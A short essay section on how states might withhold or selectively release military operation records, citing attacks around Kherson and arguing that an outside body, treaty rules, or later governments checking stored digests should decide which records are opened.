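#### States that never open the records

Even if a state seals its records perfectly, it can still refuse to show them to anyone. Altmann acknowledges that nobody knows whether states will release them. The attacks around Kherson suggest that a log would achieve little where commanders want civilians killed, since the operators' own side already had the videos.

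Letting a state release only the records that suit it may be worse than keeping them all closed. An army accused of killing ten surrendering soldiers could publish the two recordings that clear it and withhold the other eight. Someone outside the state must therefore choose which records to open, and a treaty should treat an unexplained refusal to open them as a breach in itself.

A parliamentary committee or a military inspector from outside the chain of command could make that choice if there is no treaty. Records that stay closed for years may still matter, because a new government or a court can open them and check them against digests that the old government no longer controls.
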